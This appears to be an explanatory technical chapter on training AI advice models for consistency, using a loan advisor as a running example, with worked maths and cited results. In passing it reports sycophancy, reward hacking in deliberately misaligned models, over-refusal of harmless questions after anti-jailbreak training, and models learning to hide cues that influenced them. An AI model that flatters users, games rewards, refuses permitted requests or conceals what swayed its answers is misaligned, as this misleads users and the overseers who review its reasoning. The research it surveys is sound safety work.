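Stability is not always worth increasing. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, studied how firmly models hold factual beliefs. They define the stability of a belief $P$ as

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x},$$

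where $x$ runs over the other statements that the model doesn't reject and $t$ is the lowest probability at which it counts as believing something. They estimated these probabilities from the models' internal activity. A model might find "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable. But if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable.

They tested 12 models on cities, medical treatments and word definitions, for 36 combinations of model and subject. Within each, they paired beliefs of similar probability and challenged the model three times about each one. In 30 of the 36 combinations (83.3%), the model's confidence moved more on average for the less stable beliefs. Most individual results were imprecise, and only 11 had a 95% interval entirely above zero. The overall direction is fairly consistent, but the stability measure is a poor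 predictor for any one model and subject.

Dies and colleagues present their measure as a description rather than a score to optimise, because a false belief that survives all counterevidence would be highly stable. The measures for the loan advisor have the same limitation. A developer could halve every jump by replacing a random half of the advisor's answers with coin tosses. The jump of 0.32 at 620 would fall to 0.16, below the bar for 20 gaps, and the approval rate for applicants at 640 would fall from 90% to 70%.

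## How to train a model for local consistency

Because an advisor that refuses everyone is perfectly stable, the training objective needs two parts, one that rewards right answers and one that penalises large differences between similar cases. A general form is

$$\min_\theta\ \ell(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{(x,x')} \max\big(0,\ |f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')| - L\,d(x,x')\big)^2 .$$

$\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's probability of approval for case $x$. The task loss $\ell$ measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers in the training data. The sum runs over pairs of nearby cases, and a pair adds nothing if its outputs differ by no more than the Lipschitz condition allows. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for consistency.

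### One pair by hand

Take two applicants with credit scores of 619 and 620, and suppose that the first defaulted and the second repaid. Under the 40-point metric, with $L = 1$, their approval probabilities may differ by 0.025. With squared error as the task loss, the objective for this pair is

$$f(619)^2 + \big(1-f(620)\big)^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ f(620)-f(619)-0.025\big)^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero puts the two probabilities equally far from 0.5, with a gap between them of $(1+0.05\lambda)/(1+2\lambda)$.

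| $\lambda$ | Approval probability at 619 | Approval probability at 620 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

If $\lambda$ is too small, the model treats two nearly identical people as opposites because one of them happened to default. A very large $\lambda$ does no further harm here, because the penalty stops once the gap falls to 0.025. Many methods leave out this allowance and penalise every difference, so the gap becomes $1/(1+2\lambda)$. This shrinks towards zero as $\lambda$ grows, and a large enough $\lambda$ gives everyone from 600 to 640 almost the same probability.

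At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty has changed the scores a great deal, but an advisor that always gives the more probable answer still makes the same recommendations, refusing at 619 and approving at 620.

### Penalties for tables of personal data

Researchers first developed these objectives for models that read a fixed list of facts about each person. The method in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) starts from a real applicant and searches the cases that the metric counts as close to hers for the one where the model's error is largest. It then adjusts the model to reduce that error, using the real applicant's outcome as the right answer. *SenSeI* (Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) instead searches for the similar case whose output differs most from the applicant's and penalises the difference.

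Another approach penalises all nearby pairs at once. Graph-Laplacian smoothing, named after a matrix that describes which cases are neighbours, adds the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\big(f(x_i)-f(x_j)\big)^2,$$

where the weight $W_{ij}$ is larger for closer pairs and zero beyond a chosen radius. Zhao and Ng instead square each person's distance from the average of her neighbours and penalise the mean of those squares.

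The local method interferes less with a gradual, proportional response than the Laplacian penalty does. Suppose there is one applicant at each credit score and only scores one point apart count as neighbours. With weights of 1, the Laplacian penalty is 1 for a cliff from 0 to 1 and $40 \times 0.025^2 = 0.025$ for an even climb over 40 points, which is 40 times smaller. If the neighbourhood average weights the applicant and her two neighbours equally, the local method's penalty is 1,600 times smaller for the climb than for the cliff, because everyone in the middle of the climb matches her neighbours' average.

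Zhao and Ng compared these methods by predicting whether each of 46,447 Americans in census records earned over $50,000. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for low earners. The last column gives the share of people whose prediction differed from their neighbours' average by more than 0.005.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Out of line with neighbours |
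|---|---|---|
| Train on the worst similar case | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Penalise the most different similar case | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Change training labels so that similar people's agree | 74.8–75.8% | 55–56% |
| Graph-Laplacian smoothing | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Local predictive consistency (two versions) | 73.5–73.7% | 17.7–18.1% |

The last two methods are nearly tied. Their lead over the others is less certain, since the last column reports the quantity that local predictive consistency minimises. Zhao and Ng also tuned $\lambda$ for both of them but ran the methods in the first two rows with default settings.

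Their results also show how much a strong penalty can reduce the differences between a model's predictions. On data about medical insurance charges, the largest $\lambda$ they tried cut the average difference between comparable people's predictions by 98%. Two such predictions differed by a factor of about 2.2 without the penalty and by about 2% with it. Zhao and Ng ran this setting to show the direction of the effect, not to recommend it. A model that predicts nearly the same charge for everyone it treats as comparable no longer responds to most of the facts about them.

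A model can drift to a middle answer in the same way if it is trained on the penalty alone. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues first train a credit model with a task loss and a Laplacian penalty, then fine-tune it with only the penalty on new applicants whose outcomes are not yet known. The penalty is smallest when everyone gets the same prediction, so the result depends on stopping the fine-tuning early enough.

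### Training a language model to ignore a cue

Consistency training applies a related idea to language models, for changes that shouldn't matter at all. Most of this work targets sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced, the developer:

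1. takes a question with no misleading cue and records the model's own answer
2. adds a cue, such as a remark that the user prefers a wrong option
3. fine-tunes the model to give the recorded answer, word for word, to the question with the cue.

The other version trains the model to produce matching activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, on the text that the two prompts share. To check that this could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the plain question into a small model while it read the question with the cue. The model then resisted the cue 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training with either version reduced sycophancy about equally, without lowering accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

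The drawbacks were clearer with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request. Training on answers cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless questions that looked harmful. The version trained on activations answered 88.3% of them, but stopped far fewer jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to ignore too much.

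For advice, that risk depends on which changes the developer declares irrelevant. *Position* (2026), which argues for making self-consistency a training goal, proposes that many answers should stay the same when the question is paraphrased or the user's apparent background changes, though it adds that models are often right to respond to who the user is. In one training pair from Africa and Mani's *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), a user asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and in the second version adds that she is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. Training teaches the model to answer as if she hadn't said so. That may be right for an emergency fund, but her attitude to risk is one of the main facts to consider when advising her on retirement savings.

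If the developer always uses the loan advisor's more probable answer as the training target, training turns a gradual change in its answers near the threshold into an abrupt switch between credit scores of 619 and 620. Drawing the target at random according to the advisor's own probabilities avoids this on average.

### Matching rates instead of words

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes another drawback of copying whole answers. An answer to the plain question never mentions the cue, so training on it also teaches the model not to mention the cue. In the paper's tests, models trained this way became less likely to mention a cue even when it had swayed them. A loan officer who reads the advisor's reasons would then be less likely to notice the influence.

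Their alternative compares only how often a chosen behaviour occurs. For each version of a question, the program draws many answers and computes the share $p$ that show the behaviour. An answer to the altered version then earns the reward

$$r = -(p - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the rate for the reference version and $T$ is 1 if this answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Suppose a paraphrase of the loan application gets 60% approvals and the reference wording gets 50%. Each approval of the paraphrase earns $-0.1 \times 0.4 = -0.04$ and each refusal earns $+0.06$, so training makes refusals more common until the rates match. The reward depends only on the decision, which leaves the model free to explain it in any words.

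Imran and colleagues trained two open models to resist one kind of misleading cue and tested them on five others. With Llama 3.1 8B, their method, rate matching, and the older method reduced the influence of the new cues equally. With OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, only rate matching reduced their influence on average. Rate matching did not significantly reduce how often either model mentioned any of the new cues. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the older method, but it required sampling 256 answers to each.

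This method suits advice better than copying text does. It can use the average over a set of paraphrases as the reference, so nobody has to decide which wording is neutral, and it works with rates, as a response curve does. A developer could in principle extend it to relevant facts by letting the rates for 619 and 620 differ by up to $L\,d(x,x')$, but Imran and colleagues tested only irrelevant cues.

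*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) matches other quantities further inside the network, including the weights that determine which words the model attends to. Matching more of the computation leaves the model less room to react to the cue, but it doesn't make it easier for the developer to tell which changes are irrelevant.

### When the consistent answer is wrong

Consistency training relies on the model already answering the plain question well. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't by applying seven consistency methods to 108 open models that they had trained to misbehave. The table gives the average change in the rate of misbehaviour, in percentage points, for the two methods described above. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

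| Behaviour | Training on answers | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

One proposed explanation is that the reward-hacking models misbehaved in many different ways, so the behaviour did not persist when the prompt changed, while the sycophantic models followed one stable pattern of praise and agreement, which training then reinforced. Training on activations raised sycophancy by more than chance would explain, though the rise from training on answers could be chance. The methods that select or revise a model's own answers had a strong effect (19.8 points) in Llama models without instruction training and no effect in those with it.

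If an advisor wrongly refuses everyone below 650, however the request is worded, consistency training provides no signal to move the threshold and may make the error harder to correct. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this problem by keeping only jailbreak examples where the model had handled the plain request safely. Using the same filter for advice requires someone to know the right recommendation.

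### Pairs whose right answers differ

Adding training pairs in which the answer should change corrects a model that ignores too much. For example, two applications that differ only in the applicant's name should get the same answer, while two that differ in whether she has missed nine payments should get opposite answers. A model that ignores both differences will answer one application in the second pair incorrectly.

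Two thirds of Dong and colleagues' questions about tools belong to a pair in which the same tool helps in one situation and does harm in another. The researchers trained four open models on the right answers to half of the questions and tested them on the other half, which shared no situations or tool records with the first. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. The models also became more sensitive to the evidence, as measured by the slope of the response curve. Shuffling the answers during training lowered accuracy, so practice with the format doesn't explain the gain.

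But the gain did not carry over to six other tests of when to act. A developer who wants an advisor to respond properly to debts should therefore train it on debt cases rather than expect humidifier exercises to help.

Training pairs that sit too close together on either side of a threshold can teach the model to change its answer abruptly, as when 619 is labeled "refuse" and 620 "approve". The cases in a pair should be far enough apart to deserve opposite answers, such as 580 and 660, or the labels should be approval probabilities, such as 0.475 at 619 and 0.5 at 620. The developer also needs a penalty to keep the approval probability from rising too steeply, and distant pairs to keep its slope from falling to zero.

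### Moving the threshold without changing the slope

Dong and colleagues also found a way to move a model's crossing point while leaving the slope roughly unchanged. They first computed the average difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". Adding that difference to the activations while the model answers, a technique called steering, makes it more likely to say "yes". They then used distillation to make the change permanent, training an unsteered copy to reproduce the steered model's probabilities.

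| Model | Slope: before | Slope: after distillation | Slope: after training on right answers | Crossing point: before | Crossing point: after distillation | Crossing point: after training on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 |
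| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 |

Distillation did not significantly change any model's slope, though the measurements for Qwen3-8B and Mistral were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change. Steering in a random direction moved the crossing point at most a fifth as far. When Dong and colleagues strengthened the random steering until it disturbed the answers as much, either the crossing point stayed in place or the model gave the same answer to everything.

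The shift carried over to all six outside tests. Accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too cautious, but where a model had been too ready to act, it usually fell by up to four points, and in one case by about ten. Much of the shift was a stronger preference for the word "yes", since most of it changed sign when the question was reversed.

Distillation therefore helps a lender whose advisor is too strict or too lenient, but it doesn't help with a cliff. If the advisor reports a score, changing the threshold is simpler than distillation. On tests with a fixed answer word, Dong and colleagues found that adding a constant to that word's logit worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons.

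*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a related method that trains the model's stated rule and its behaviour to agree. Training can change either one, for example by making the model refuse a request that its rule forbids or by relaxing the rule. An advisor that claims to approve from 620 upwards would then either do so or describe its threshold differently. This makes the threshold easier to predict but does not make the advice near it more gradual.

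### Smoother boundaries

Ragged boundaries are a separate fault. Zhao and colleagues, who found isolated patches of the wrong label in models' answers, also tried to remove them by training. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on the 128 labelled examples from a single task didn't help. Fine-tuning Llama models on 1,000 invented tasks, whose true boundaries were lines, circles or crescents, made the models' boundaries smoother on tasks they had not seen. In each training task, the models were given between 8 and 128 labelled points and had to predict the labels of the rest. Training on straight-line tasks alone also smoothed the boundaries on curved tasks and on tasks with three or four labels.

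Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by looking at plots, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The result is also about the shape of the boundary, not the size of the jump across it. A straight boundary has no islands, but applicants on either side of it still get opposite answers.

They also smoothed the boundary without training, by adding labeled examples to the prompt. Choosing the points the model was least sure about made the boundary smoother than choosing points at random. A near-perfect classifier supplied the labels, but a lender has no such source for borderline applicants, who are the hardest to label.

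### Why a Lipschitz bound on the network isn't enough

The Lipschitz condition can also be built into the network itself. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, process text in layers. The researchers capped how much each layer could amplify a difference in its input, and from those caps they computed a limit for the whole network.

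A small transformer limited to amplifying input changes by at most a factor of 10 predicted the next token of internet text correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary one. It matched the ordinary model only when the limit was raised to $10^{264}$, which is no constraint in practice. The true amplification is probably far smaller, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer.

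A tight limit would still not give similar applicants similar advice, because it applies to distances between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, rather than to differences between applicants. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the largest change at any position in the text. Changing one word, so that "has missed no payments" becomes "has missed nine payments", can therefore move an application as far from the original as replacing most of its words with plainer ones, even though the first edit greatly changes the applicant's case and the second keeps the facts the same.

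Changing a single word can also move the input a long way. On the scale that Newhouse and colleagues use, two tokens with unrelated embeddings are about 1.4 apart, so a limit of 10 allows the logit of "approve" minus the logit of "refuse" to change by 14 when one word changes. That is enough to take the probability of approval from 0.1% to 99.9%.

A developer can also meet any such limit without changing its advisor's recommendations. Newhouse and colleagues cite the observation that dividing a classifier's logits by $L$ turns a limit of $L$ into a limit of 1. The division doesn't change which of the two logits is larger, so an advisor that always gives the more probable answer will give the same answers as before.

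Limiting how sharply a model's output can change with its input makes more sense when the distance between two inputs reflects how different the cases are. Newhouse and colleagues trained two image classifiers with the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a limit of 15 and the other with a limit of about 7,600. The first stayed accurate under larger deliberate changes to the pixels. For loans, the equivalent would be a small scoring formula that takes income, debts and credit score as numbers and has a limited slope in each. A language model could extract those numbers from the application, though an extraction error could still change the result.

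### Asking for consistency in the prompt

Prompting takes much less compute than training. In *Metric-Fair Prompting*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) paired each of 1,273 questions from an American medical exam with the most similar other question, measured by text embeddings. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open model, both questions at once and told it to identify the decisive clinical facts, score every option and give similar scores to similar cases. If a question appeared in several pairs and got conflicting answers, the model reviewed them and kept the one it was more confident about. Its accuracy rose from 68% to 84%.

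That is a large gain, but it's weak evidence that the model followed a Lipschitz rule. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, but not how often similar questions got consistent answers. They also did not test the same pairs without the fairness instructions, so the gain could come from the advice to look for decisive facts or from the second review. Their three closest pairs had similarities of 0.96, 0.90 and 0.83, which suggests that most questions had no close match whose answer could help.

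Using the method for advice would also require putting another client's file in the prompt, and a client's recommendation could depend on whose file it was. The clarifying question and the style standardisation described earlier don't require training either, and they need only the client's own case.

### Smoothing over a real jump

A consistency penalty penalizes justified jumps in advice as well as unjustified ones. Two carers who earn £191 and £192 a week need opposite advice about working an extra hour, because only the second would go over the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance. If the metric puts them 0.025 apart, the calculation for the loan pair applies here too, and with $\lambda = 10$ the advisor would recommend the extra hour to the second carer 46% of the time.

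By some measures of fairness, this would be an improvement. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues take pairs of similar cases whose true outcomes differed, and score a model by how much adding a penalty increases the share of pairs that get the same prediction. This is reasonable if the outcomes differed by luck, as they may have for the borrowers at 619 and 620. For the carers, however, the advisor would score higher for missing the rule.

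The solution is to use the list of justified jumps during training as well as testing. The developer can exclude from the penalty any pair that straddles a listed jump, which in graph-Laplacian smoothing means setting $W_{ij}$ to zero for that pair. Alternatively, the developer can use a metric that measures distance by consequences, which puts the two carers far apart. Either way, the developer has to update the list and retrain the model when the rules change.

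### Better scores and the same decisions

The penalty changed only the scores in the loan pair, but in real data it also changes some decisions. When Zhao and Ng increased $\lambda$ on records used to predict reoffending, the average agreement between a person's yes/no prediction and those of her neighbours rose from 88% to 99%. But a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer would also score close to 100%.

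Inconsistent scores and inconsistent decisions often affected different people. In the reoffending data, the correlation between the two measures was close to zero for many settings. A reviewer who looked only at the scores could therefore miss the applicants with the strongest grounds for complaint.

The developer should test the trained model on new cases, at the same approval rate as before training. If fewer recommendations flip when the wording changes and the positive controls still work, the training has helped applicants.

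### What researchers have tested

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Worst-case training, Laplacian smoothing, local predictive consistency | Tables of personal data, including income, credit, reoffending and insurance |
| Consistency training and rate matching | Mainly questions with misleading cues, jailbreaks and deliberately misaligned models |
| Training on paired cases, distillation from a steered copy | Whether a tool would help, and other tests of when to act |
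| Fine-tuning on invented tasks | Pairs of numbers with labels |
| Lipschitz-bounded transformers | Predicting the next token |
| Metric-fair prompting | Medical exam questions |

None of these studies trained a language model to give advice and then measured whether its recommendations changed gradually with a client's facts. The credit model of Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues is the closest in subject, but it is a simple statistical model that takes tabular data as input. Africa and Mani included personal finance questions in their experiments, but they counted harmful answers rather than comparing the advice given to similar clients.
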